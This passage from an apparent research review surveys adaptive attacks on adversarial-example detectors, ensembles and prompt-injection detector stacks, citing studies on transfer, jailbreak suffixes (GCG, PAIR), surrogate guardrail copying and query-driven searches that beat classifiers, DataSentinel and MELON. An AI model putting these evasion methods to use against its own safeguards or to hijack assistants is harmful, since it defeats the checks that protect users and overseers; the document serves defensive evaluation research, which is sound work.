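A joint objective, which combines the classifier's and detector's scores, works badly when the scores are on different scales. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flags an image if the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered using their first joint objective, because no single weight suited its score throughout the search. They then looked for images that fooled every randomised copy of the classifier in a sample, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. On photographs, this took five times the usual distortion, but the distortion was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner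 called this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

The terms can also conflict. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) noticed that attacks often used their limited distortion to fool the detector far more thoroughly than necessary while the classifier still gave the right label. Sometimes each step against one undid the last step against the other. They changed the search so that each step targets only one of the two, and in one version they also removed the part of the step that would disturb the other. In earlier evaluations of four detectors, attacks had succeeded at most 13% of the time. With the new search, and with each detector set to flag 5% of harmless images, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time under a tight distortion limit and 100% of the time under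 the usual one.

Some detectors combine checks that conflict by design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied a detector that flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's label, or if the label is too hard to change deliberately. An adversarial image must therefore be far enough from the classifier's decision boundary to pass the first check, but close enough to pass the second. The detector's developers had tested it with an attack that minimized the sum of four losses, which was unlikely to reduce all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. When an attack on several checks at once fails, the attacker may simply have chosen a poor objective.

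### Ensembles trained to differ

If conflicting gradients hamper attackers, a defender might create the conflict on purpose by training an ensemble's members to have different weaknesses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced a method called ADP, which rewards members for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong labels. It claimed much better resistance even to attackers with full access. Its strongest ensemble kept 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no pixel value could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The usual limit in this field is 8/255, or about 0.031.)

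Tramèr and colleagues found that the developers had run their main attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and then adding a different kind of attack brought it to 0%. They also retested an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each member learns a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5% at the usual limit.

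Later methods targeted the weaknesses that ensemble members share more directly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced GAL, which trains the members' gradients to point in different directions, but the paper claimed protection only against attacks transferred from other models. *DVERGE* (2020) trains each member on images that exploit another member's weaknesses, and *TRS* (2021) combines diverse gradients with smoother models.

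*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) showed that tests with standard attacks had overestimated the robustness of all these ensembles. When members' gradients point in different directions, their average is small or misleading, so an ordinary attack stalls even though images that fool the ensemble exist. The MORA attack gives more weight to the members whose answers most affect the ensemble's output, and stops targeting members it has already fooled. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.01 limit for ensembles that average their members' probabilities.

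| Defence | Members | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 3 | 19% | 1% |
| GAL | 8 | 56% | 27% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47% | 25% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 60% | 56% |
| TRS | 3 | 20% | 8% |
| TRS | 8 | 24% | 16% |

The eight-member DVERGE ensemble resisted attacks well at a perturbation limit of 0.01, so training for diversity can provide some robustness. But that is only a third of the usual limit, and at 0.02 the accuracy of most of the ensembles fell to 0% or close to it.

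Robustness also depended on how the ensemble combined its members' outputs. Yu and colleagues could fool an eight-member ensemble that averages probabilities by fooling only three members, because a few confident wrong answers outweighed the rest. Majority voting was less robust than averaging for most of the ensembles, even though it requires the attacker to fool at least half the members. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept 46% accuracy under attack with voting, 56% with averaged probabilities and 60% with summed raw scores.

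### Many weak defences

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built their defence from many classifiers, training 72 for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a photograph collection with 100 labels. Each classifier receives the image after a different transformation, such as rotation, shifting or noise removal, and the ensemble combines their outputs by a vote or an average. For each of nine static attacks on the digits, at least one of the five ensembles had a lower error rate than the established defences tested alongside them.

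Meng and colleagues' test against an attacker with full access was much weaker because it used a single-step gradient method, which Carlini and Wagner had already warned was not enough to establish robustness. Even against this attack, ATHENA's error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than the undefended model's, though each attack took about five times as long to compute. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) later presented adaptive attacks designed for transformation-based ensembles and concluded that such ensembles "cannot provide expected robustness".

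### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) revived the idea. Its system makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to one network, with extra classifiers attached to the intermediate layers. For each label it uses the third-highest of the layers' adjusted scores, so one or two fooled layers can't promote a wrong label by themselves. The paper reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. An unlimited attack on the system produced pictures that people could recognise as the target object, an effect previously seen in robust models.

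Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system from its public code. Under the standard attack, its accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They then adapted the attack. On CIFAR-10, running 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54%. Creating attack images against a copy that used a plain average, then testing them on the real system, lowered it to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the system's random choices and tuning the attack further lowered it to 11%. The same approach lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14%.

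Zhang and colleagues first reported an even more complete break, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a bug had let their attack change pixels by up to twenty times the permitted amount. Fort argued that the defence keeps some real robustness against attacks that stay within the limit, and that those attacks often alter images in ways that make sense to people. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, so some resistance survives, but far less than originally claimed. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, a precaution that would also suit tests of text detectors.

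*CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, reviewed conflicting results and called it unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, got better results from the error-correcting design by changing its architecture and promoting diversity. Training on attacks helped further, but they say that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

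### Adversarial training and certificates

Zhang and colleagues write that all defences supported only by experiments have eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to label the altered images correctly.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, measured how much an ensemble adds to adversarial training. After 500 attack steps at the usual limit, two ordinary networks averaged together kept 2% accuracy, while a single adversarially trained network kept 44%. Two networks adversarially trained separately kept 47% as a pair, the same as one network of about twice the size. When the researchers attacked and trained the pair as a single model, it kept 52%. Most of the protection therefore came from adversarial training, and training the pair jointly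 added about five points. This protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95% for the ordinary pair to 87%.

These gains look more durable than the others. When Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at a limit of 0.03, accuracy fell only from 45% to 43% with three members and from 41% to 39% with eight, so the larger ensemble was weaker.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation, though. Tramèr and colleagues expected one defense, which used a separate adversarially trained detector for each label, to resist their attacks. But its developers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of many detectors when only one mattered. With a better objective, Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

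Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead. In randomised smoothing, a model classifies many noisy copies of an image, often about a thousand, and the ensemble of its answers is decided by the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's true share of the answers is at least p, no change with a distortion below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 0.58. The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It applies to any attack within that distance, however clever, but does not cover larger changes.

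### What carries over to text

Gradients are less useful against text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can. A gradient only suggests which substitutions might help, and the attacker has to try them. This slows the search but doesn't necessarily stop it. Colour reduction also removes gradients, because a small change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding. He et al. left colour reduction out of the gradient calculation, checked each intermediate image against it, and still succeeded every time. Tramèr et al. also found that searches using only a model's scores or decisions sometimes work better than gradients.

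In another respect, text gives the attacker more freedom. Nearly all the image results depend on a limit on how much the picture may change, but an injected email doesn't have to resemble an original email. The attacker can change its topic, tone, length or language, so the joint objective doesn't need to limit the size of the change. It must still require the text to make the assistant carry out the attacker's task. A stack that forces an image attacker to use 60% more distortion makes the attack harder, but an attacker who has to rewrite 60% more of an email may be no worse off. This freedom also weakens the two image defences with the best record, since both are designed around small changes and have no obvious equivalent for paraphrases.

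The image results are an imperfect guide to injection stacks. Most of the ensembles averaged their members' outputs or took a vote, so an attacker could succeed without fooling every member. That isn't possible when any one detector can veto an input. He et al. did test a veto, but all three of their detectors relied on neural networks, while a stack of pattern rules and a language model judge is more varied.

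Most of the image attackers also had full access to every component, which an attacker facing a commercial product usually lacks. Carlini and Wagner tested how much this access matters for the randomised detector that had best resisted their attacks. An attacker who could study only a similar model, trained on different data, still fooled the real one 98% of the time on handwritten digits, but had to distort the images about 15% more than an attacker with full access.

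## Does an input that fools one detector fool the others?

An attacker who can't study a deployed stack can still prepare attacks on a surrogate, a model they can study freely, and hope the attacks transfer, meaning they also work on the stack. A stack would protect no better than a single detector if every input that fooled one detector also fooled the rest. If attacks never transferred, having a copy of one detector wouldn't help an attacker beat the others.

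Suppose a stack has four detectors and the attacker has a copy of one, so they can write inputs that reliably evade it. If each of the other three independently misses 20% of those inputs, 0.8% get through the whole stack. If the other three all miss the same 20%, then 20% get through. Most measurements fall between these extremes.

A transfer rate also has to be compared with the target detector's usual miss rate. A detector that misses 20% of ordinary attacks will probably miss about 20% of attacks prepared on an unrelated model, even if the preparation had no effect. Only the excess is due to transfer. Some researchers account for this by counting only inputs that the target caught before the attacker altered them.

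### Why attacks transfer

One explanation is that detectors trained on the same public collections of injections have the same gaps.

Another is a shared base model. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) lists the origins of several popular detectors. Both versions of Protect AI's detector are built on DeBERTa-v3-base, a BERT-family model, and Meta's Prompt Guard is built on the multilingual version of that model. A deployer who uses detectors from two vendors may therefore end up with two built on closely related models.

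Detectors can also rely on the same fragile features, which are patterns that predict the right label in the training data but that an attacker can change without changing what the text does. For example, an order to disregard earlier instructions is a good sign of an injection, but an injection can work without one. Very different detectors may all learn this pattern because it is useful, and an attack that avoids it is then harder for all of them to detect.

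*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers a hypothesis that would cover all three causes: a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between models that represent inputs similarly. To measure similarity, it takes a large set of prompts and finds each prompt's k nearest neighbours inside each model. If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the neighbours of prompt x in models A and B, the similarity is

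average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

If the two models agree on seven of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours, that prompt contributes 0.7.

### Jailbreak suffixes

The best-known early evidence of transfer between language models came from jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses a model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The search produced suffixes, usually gibberish, that made a model comply when an attacker added them to a harmful request. Suffixes optimised on two sizes of the open model Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5 (87.9% of the time), PaLM-2 (66%) and GPT-4 (53.6%), but rarely on Claude 2 (2.1%). Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so shared data may explain part of this pattern.

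*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later found much less consistent transfer when it tested such suffixes on 13 open models. Models safety-trained by comparing better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimized directly against them, while models trained only on example answers were highly susceptible. A suffix may therefore fail to transfer because the target is hard to attack in general, rather than because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's.

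Readable attacks seem to transfer between models better than unreadable ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared GCG with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. Prompts that PAIR developed against Vicuna transferred better than GCG's to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The proposed explanation is that readable prompts exploit meaning, and language models trained on similar data have similar weaknesses in how they handle meaning.

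### Six detectors under the same attacks

Hackett and colleagues attacked six injection detectors, including Microsoft's closed Azure Prompt Shield, with 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, though they tested two of the detectors on only one of these sets. In one experiment they applied twelve kinds of character change, such as swapping letters for lookalikes. These changes require no knowledge of the detector.

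When applied to injections, the twelve changes had an average success rate of 88% against Vijil's detector, 72% against Azure's, 70% against Prompt Guard and 20% against the second version of Protect AI's detector. One change succeeded on every injection against every detector, so a stack of all of them would also have missed every attack that used it.

This is strong evidence that the detectors share a blind spot, but it may be easy to fix because the change leaves unusual characters in the text that a simple filter could look for. Hackett and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled it harmless, whether or not an assistant would carry it out.

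Their other attacks replaced or misspelled the words that most influenced a detector's decision, and the detectors differed far more in how well they resisted these. The average success rate on injections was 95% against Protect AI's first version, 68% against its second and 63% against Azure, but only 3% against Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard, which was weak against altered characters, resisted altered words well, even though its base model is closely related to Protect AI's.

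Azure returns only a label, so an attacker can't easily tell which words affect the result. Hackett and colleagues therefore ranked the words with the open Protect AI detector and used that ranking to attack Azure. Seven of the eight attack methods then worked better on injections. The average success rate rose from about 64% to 70%, and the best method reached 73%. On jailbreaks, the average rose from 13% to about 15%, a difference of only one or two prompts out of 78.

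The attack took only the ranking from the open detector. It still sent its altered prompts to Azure and used the answers. The experiment therefore measures how much an open detector helps an attacker who can already query the closed one, and it helped modestly. It does not show how many finished attacks would have transferred without any queries to Azure.

### Building or finding a surrogate

If no open model resembles the target, an attacker can try to build one from the target's answers. Yao, Xia and colleagues did this for the safeguards around ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025). They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model, using scores from the target system as rewards. After each round, they generated new training prompts from those on which the copy and the target disagreed most. Copying one system cost less than $85 in access fees.

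The copies matched the originals on more than 92% of questions in a multiple-choice test of values, but a test of ethical preferences is weak evidence of how a system treats hidden instructions. On the jailbreak set, an independent classifier gave ChatGPT's replies an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's replies 0.201, so the copy was much less protective. The gap was smaller on injections, where ChatGPT scored 0.164 and the copy 0.219. Yao and colleagues did not test whether attacks that beat the copy also beat the original, which is what an attacker would care about.

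Copying would be a particular problem for stacks if it worked well, because an attacker needs only one surrogate to imitate a stack's final decision, however many detectors contribute to it.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested finished attacks in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. They targeted assistants rather than detectors. The assistants' developers had used a method called SecAlign to train them to ignore instructions in outside data. Ordinary GCG rarely beats these models, so the researchers attacked a series of versions saved during training, from the least defended to the most, and started each search from the suffix that had beaten the previous version. They call this method Checkpoint-GCG.

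They used it to find one suffix that worked across many prompts on a defended version of Meta's Llama 3. There, it succeeded on 75.3% of 198 new prompts. They then tried the suffix, unchanged, on a defended Llama 3.1 that Meta had released separately, with a newer version of the same defence. It still succeeded 63.9% of the time. Five more optimisation steps, using the new model's weights, raised this to 78.3%.

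Suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on the same target. Across the three families tested, the attack transferred within a model family but not between families. This suggests that adding a second detector built on a neighbouring version of the same model would give a stack little extra protection against such an attack.

Ordinary GCG suffixes from the Llama surrogate also transferred 0% of the time, but they had failed on the surrogate too. An evaluator who tested only those suffixes might have attributed the lack of transfer to the difference between the two models, when the actual cause was a weak attack.

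### Where transfer fails

The lowest transfer rates between safety classifiers come from models that screen images along with text. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to harmless photographs so that a guard model would flag them as unsafe. With full access to one of four guard models, they succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the same images caused a false alarm in the other three. They attribute the gap to the models' different vision encoders, which turn images into numbers.

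These figures are limited evidence about evasion because the attack forces false alarms rather than misses, and a change that makes a model flag a harmless input may transfer differently from one that hides a harmful one. The researchers also had no reason to make the attack transfer. They imagine a company that sabotages a competitor's service and would not want the images to trigger its own guard model. Under the veto rule, low transfer does not protect against this kind of sabotage, since a single false alarm blocks the user.

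Altering an injection to fool one detector can even raise the attack score another gives it. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Biswas added a short message to each injection, telling a language model judge that the content was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, but the average score from Prompt Guard 2, which does not follow instructions, also rose, from 0.03 to 0.35. An attacker facing a stack with both detectors would have needed a different method.

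### What predicts transfer

Detectors in these studies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. To separate their effects, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbones (the underlying network designs), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images until it classified them as real, then tested those images on the other 59.

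The researchers ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and CW-EOT, which looks for changes that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or blurred with noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they targeted. The table gives the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when two detectors shared one characteristic, with the other measured characteristics held fixed.

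| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing any of the four characteristics increased transfer under both attacks, but the characteristics ranked differently under each. A defender who had tested only with AutoAttack might have combined two backbones and kept the same training data, leaving a large overlap for CW-EOT to exploit. It seems safer to vary the base model, its pretraining and the fine-tuning examples.

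Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, but an attacker can try several surrogates. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one altered copy of an image fooled the target 64.5% of the time after they excluded every surrogate that shared the target's backbone or had seen all of the target's training data. When they allowed every other detector as a surrogate, the rate was 96.4%.

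Those higher figures are upper limits because they assume the attacker tries every available copy. Even under the stricter rule, each image had 60 or 80 copies, made using 30 or 40 surrogates and two attacks. An attacker who could submit only one copy would do much worse. Each detector design was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect of choosing the right surrogate. The study tested purifiers, which try to clean an altered image before a classifier sees it. Attacks prepared on one purifier, the surrogate, were tried on eight others placed in front of the same classifier. They succeeded between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time against the eight purifiers, and 80.4% on average when the unprotected classifier was included. The purifiers ranged from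 simple smoothing to large generative models, so they shared weaknesses despite their different mechanisms.

When Wang and colleagues used a smoothing filter as the surrogate instead of the ninth purifier, a small generative model, the average success rate fell to 41.2%. Against DiffPure, a strong purifier, it fell from 63.6% to 7.4%. An evaluator who had only the smoothing filter would have wrongly concluded that attacks built on other purifiers rarely fool DiffPure.

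Attacks rarely transferred between ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network, even though the two shared an architecture. Attacks made on the ordinary version succeeded 0.4% of the time on the adversarially trained version, and attacks made on the adversarially trained version succeeded 5.6% of the time on the ordinary one. Among adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, transfer averaged 5.8%, partly because even direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time.

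Wang and colleagues exclude detectors from their study and expect them to behave like ordinary binary classifiers, without the shared weaknesses that come from training for robustness. So the 80.4% is not a forecast for injection stacks, but it does show that a failed attack from one surrogate model is poor evidence that a defence is safe from transfer.

### Injections in ordinary language

Optimised suffixes and altered pixels exploit details of a particular model, which may be why they transfer unevenly. But a plausible sentence in an email contains little that any text classifier would flag as an attack, so several detectors can miss it even if they don't share a base model or a quirk.

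Biswas reports the measurements closest to this question for injection detectors. The test set had 150 ordinary emails and tables, each with an added instruction to change the form of the assistant's answer, such as by translating it. The instructions were not harmful in themselves. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then used the same threshold for the documents.

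Protect AI's second version and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of these static injections, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. An open language model acting as a judge missed 80.5%.

At least 53 of the 150 injections in Biswas (35%) got past all three classifiers, which caught 46, 46 and 5 and so at most 97 between them. Biswas does not report how many injections passed every detector. If the classifiers' misses were independent, about 46% would have passed all three, and the figure could be as high as 69%. Adding the judge lowers the minimum to about 15%.

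The detectors seem to have missed the same documents for different reasons. Prompt Guard 2 gave harmlessly worded instructions scores close to zero wherever they appeared. Protect AI's detector gave them an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone, but 0.07 inside a document. Length does not explain the drop, because the score was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around the instruction and 0.007 with the same amount of coherent text.

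Many of these missed attacks would have worked. Biswas gave the injections, along with some that carried scams or misinformation, to two small open assistants with no other defence, and about two in five worked. The attacks that a detector missed worked about as often as the ones it caught, so the detectors were no better at catching the dangerous ones.

A more sensitive threshold would have helped the judge, which ranked a document with an injection above a clean one 91% of the time and flagged only 0.1% of clean documents. A new threshold would not have fixed Protect AI's detector, which flagged 40% of clean documents and tended to score them higher than the ones with injections. The overlap therefore came partly from thresholds chosen on the wrong kind of text and partly from detectors that could not distinguish documents with injections from clean ones.

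A small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, however, shows that natural wording does not defeat every stack. The test used 50 business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. One detector that had been perfect on an artificial benchmark caught none of the 30, but a combination that included two other components caught 22. This test was also static, and 30 attacks are too few to estimate reliably how often a combination would work.

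*JevOut* (2026) measured how natural text transfers between AI systems that are not injection detectors. It added passages to questions to make a model switch to a particular wrong answer. When the two systems had different base models, 21.1% to 31.2% of the passages made the second system switch to that answer. Transfer was highest between two systems that shared a base model. These rates include passages that had failed on the original system, so the rate for passages that succeeded there is probably higher.

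An injection that passes the detectors must also work on the assistant, and natural injections seem to transfer well between models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that injections that hijacked GPT-5 during web browsing also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average. Injections that hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model in this test, transferred only 39.1% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because a model that falls for most injections will also fall for most of those that hijacked GPT-5.

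Abdelnabi and colleagues tried emails from the LLMail-Inject contest on a coding assistant that was analysing a data file. Without further optimisation, the emails succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 58% in the original email assistant. Both assistants used GPT-4o, so the result shows transfer between applications, not between models. An attacker who writes in ordinary language may therefore need to know little about the target.

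### Attackers who can query the stack

Low transfer hinders an attacker who has no access to the stack, because they have to choose an input before they know whether it works, and a failed email might alert someone. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the results doesn't depend on transfer, because they can search directly for text that passes every detector. He et al. used this kind of direct search to beat three image detectors at once, though they had full access.

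Weak transfer is more useful to an attacker who gets even limited feedback. In the example with four detectors, 0.8% of prepared inputs passed the whole stack. If the attacker can test 100 such inputs and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 55%. With a commercial assistant, the attacker may be able to run these tests in their own account, where nobody else sees the failures. Low transfer gives more protection to a company that runs a private stack, as long as outsiders can't see which inputs it blocks.

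## How do injection detectors fare against attackers who adapt to them?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Six of the defences were injection detectors: four classifiers (Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) and two secret-knowledge defences (DataSentinel and MELON).

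### The attack loop

All of the attacks repeat four steps. Attackers propose candidate texts, score them, select the most promising, and update how they generate new ones. The candidates can come from gradients, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, or a person.

Nasr and colleagues used the rewriting version against the four classifiers and MELON. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts and their results, then wrote eight new ones. The search used the assistant's output and, for the classifiers, the detector's confidence score and decision. A second language model turned this information into a rating from 1 to 10, which separated near misses from attempts that were far from working. The search also kept good attempts of different lengths and styles to avoid trying only variations of one idea. Each scenario had a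 limit of 800 queries.

This is a lot of feedback for an attacker to have. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) object in *Learning to Inject* that an attacker who plants an instruction in an email or document usually can't see how the victim's assistant replies. That is true of an attack on a stranger's assistant, but less so if the attacker rehearses the attack first on their own account with the same product.

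Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools to carry out a user's tasks and the attacker's text sits in something a tool returns, such as a calendar entry. The scenarios involved office work, travel and the messaging service Slack. The table gives the results for two assistants, with the undefended control in the first row. The second and last columns also refer to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

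| Defence | Fixed template | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The control matters a lot here. An evaluator who saw only that attacks on GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Guard succeeded 75% of the time might credit Prompt Guard with stopping the other quarter. But the search also succeeded 75% of the time with no detector at all, so all of the resistance came from the model. (Protect AI's 81% is higher than the control because the researchers left out scenarios in which this detector had removed the very secret the attacker wanted to steal.)

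PIGuard did best, lowering the search's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across four assistants. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, which few deployers would accept. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to a practical false positive rate. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with ordinary tasks but also did little to stop the attacks.

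The detectors made attacks somewhat harder. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defence, 20 to 30 with most of the detectors, and 46 with PIGuard. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A detector that doubles the number of queries isn't much of an obstacle to an attacker who gets this kind of feedback, because a successful attack still takes only a few dozen.

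Many of the texts that got past the detectors presented the attacker's task as a routine step in the user's request. Out of context, they didn't look like attempts to override anyone's instructions. A classifier could catch them only by also flagging a lot of legitimate text.

### People against the same detectors

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition on AgentDojo, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote one injection at a time and watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls. They found 123 successful injections against the strictest classifier setting and 69 against MELON. Nobody had told them that a defence might be present, so they adapted to the behaviour they saw rather than to a known design.

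People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours the crowd, because up to 500 people might try a scenario that the search attempted only once, with no restarts. Even so, the search results in the table above underestimate what determined attackers can do.

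The competition also ran an undefended version of each defended challenge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A classifier that only blocks text can't make an attack easier, so the difference must come from who submitted to each version and what they had already learned. Participants may have reused text that had worked elsewhere. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. But success rates depend on the participants as much as on the defence, so neither comparison is a reliable measure of the defence's effect.

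### Detectors that rely on a secret

DataSentinel and MELON both try to force the attacker into a dilemma. DataSentinel flags a text if it stops a detection model from repeating a secret key. An attacker therefore has to write a text that keeps the detection model on task while pulling the assistant off task, and the hope is that these two aims conflict.

DataSentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no hand-designed adaptive attacks and almost none generated by GCG, which uses gradients to search for suffixes. Nasr and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, giving it 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. They adapted the joint objective from the image literature to text, scoring the attacking model on how readily the assistant produced the answer the attacker wanted and how readily the detection model repeated its key. The second part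 had 1.5 times the weight of the first.

In the test, the user asked the assistant to do one classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a passage, and the attacker tried to make it do another, such as detecting spam. The assistant did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence, and DataSentinel detected none of the attacks. The trained attacker had learned to redefine the user's task instead of replacing it, so the input contained no competing instruction that would stop the detection model from repeating its key.

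At the start of training, almost all of the attacker model's attempts failed. Midway through, a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined them into a reliable attack. If the researchers had stopped early, they would have concluded that the defence was sound.

MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. Nasr and colleagues first tested an automated search that had no information about this second run. It reached 76% success on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B because some texts happened to trigger the malicious tool call only in the original run. When they gave the search full knowledge of the published method, it quickly found texts that had different effects in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the second run secret had therefore reduced attack success by 19 points, a margin that disappears if a vendor documents the defence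 or an attacker guesses how it works.

### Did they test a stack?

Discussing classifiers, Nasr and colleagues write that "stacking additional detectors does not resolve the underlying robustness problem". They add that their attacks kept working when several guardrails were combined. This is the most direct statement about stacks in the best-known study of adaptive attacks, and sceptics of stacking could reasonably cite it.

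But it rests on very little reported data. The paper describes testing each defence in isolation, and neither the main results nor the appendices give a success rate for two detectors used together. Based on the separate results, a stack that contained PIGuard should let through at most about 71% of the attacks on Gemini, since every attack would still have to pass PIGuard. The results don't show how far below 71% the rate could fall. Adding Prompt Guard would change little if the texts that beat PIGuard also tended to beat Prompt Guard, but it might help a great deal if they tended not to.

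The setup closest to a stack in the appendices is a detector placed in front of Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained with SecAlign. The table compares it with the ordinary model.

| Detector | Success, ordinary Llama | Median queries | Success, Meta SecAlign | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
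| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |

Adding the trained model to a detector barely changed how often the search succeeded, except with MELON, but it at least doubled the median number of queries the search needed. That median leaves out failed searches, so it slightly understates the extra work. If stacked detectors behaved like this, a stack would slow attackers modestly but not stop them, which fits the pessimistic statement. However, this evidence comes from combining a detector with a hardened model, and two detectors could interact differently.

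### A contest with the defences disclosed

LLMail-Inject, the email contest, did test a stack. Participants got feedback on each objective but never saw the assistant's text. The first phase ran for eight weeks from December 2024 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The second, with stronger defences, ran for five weeks in spring 2025 and drew 90,916.

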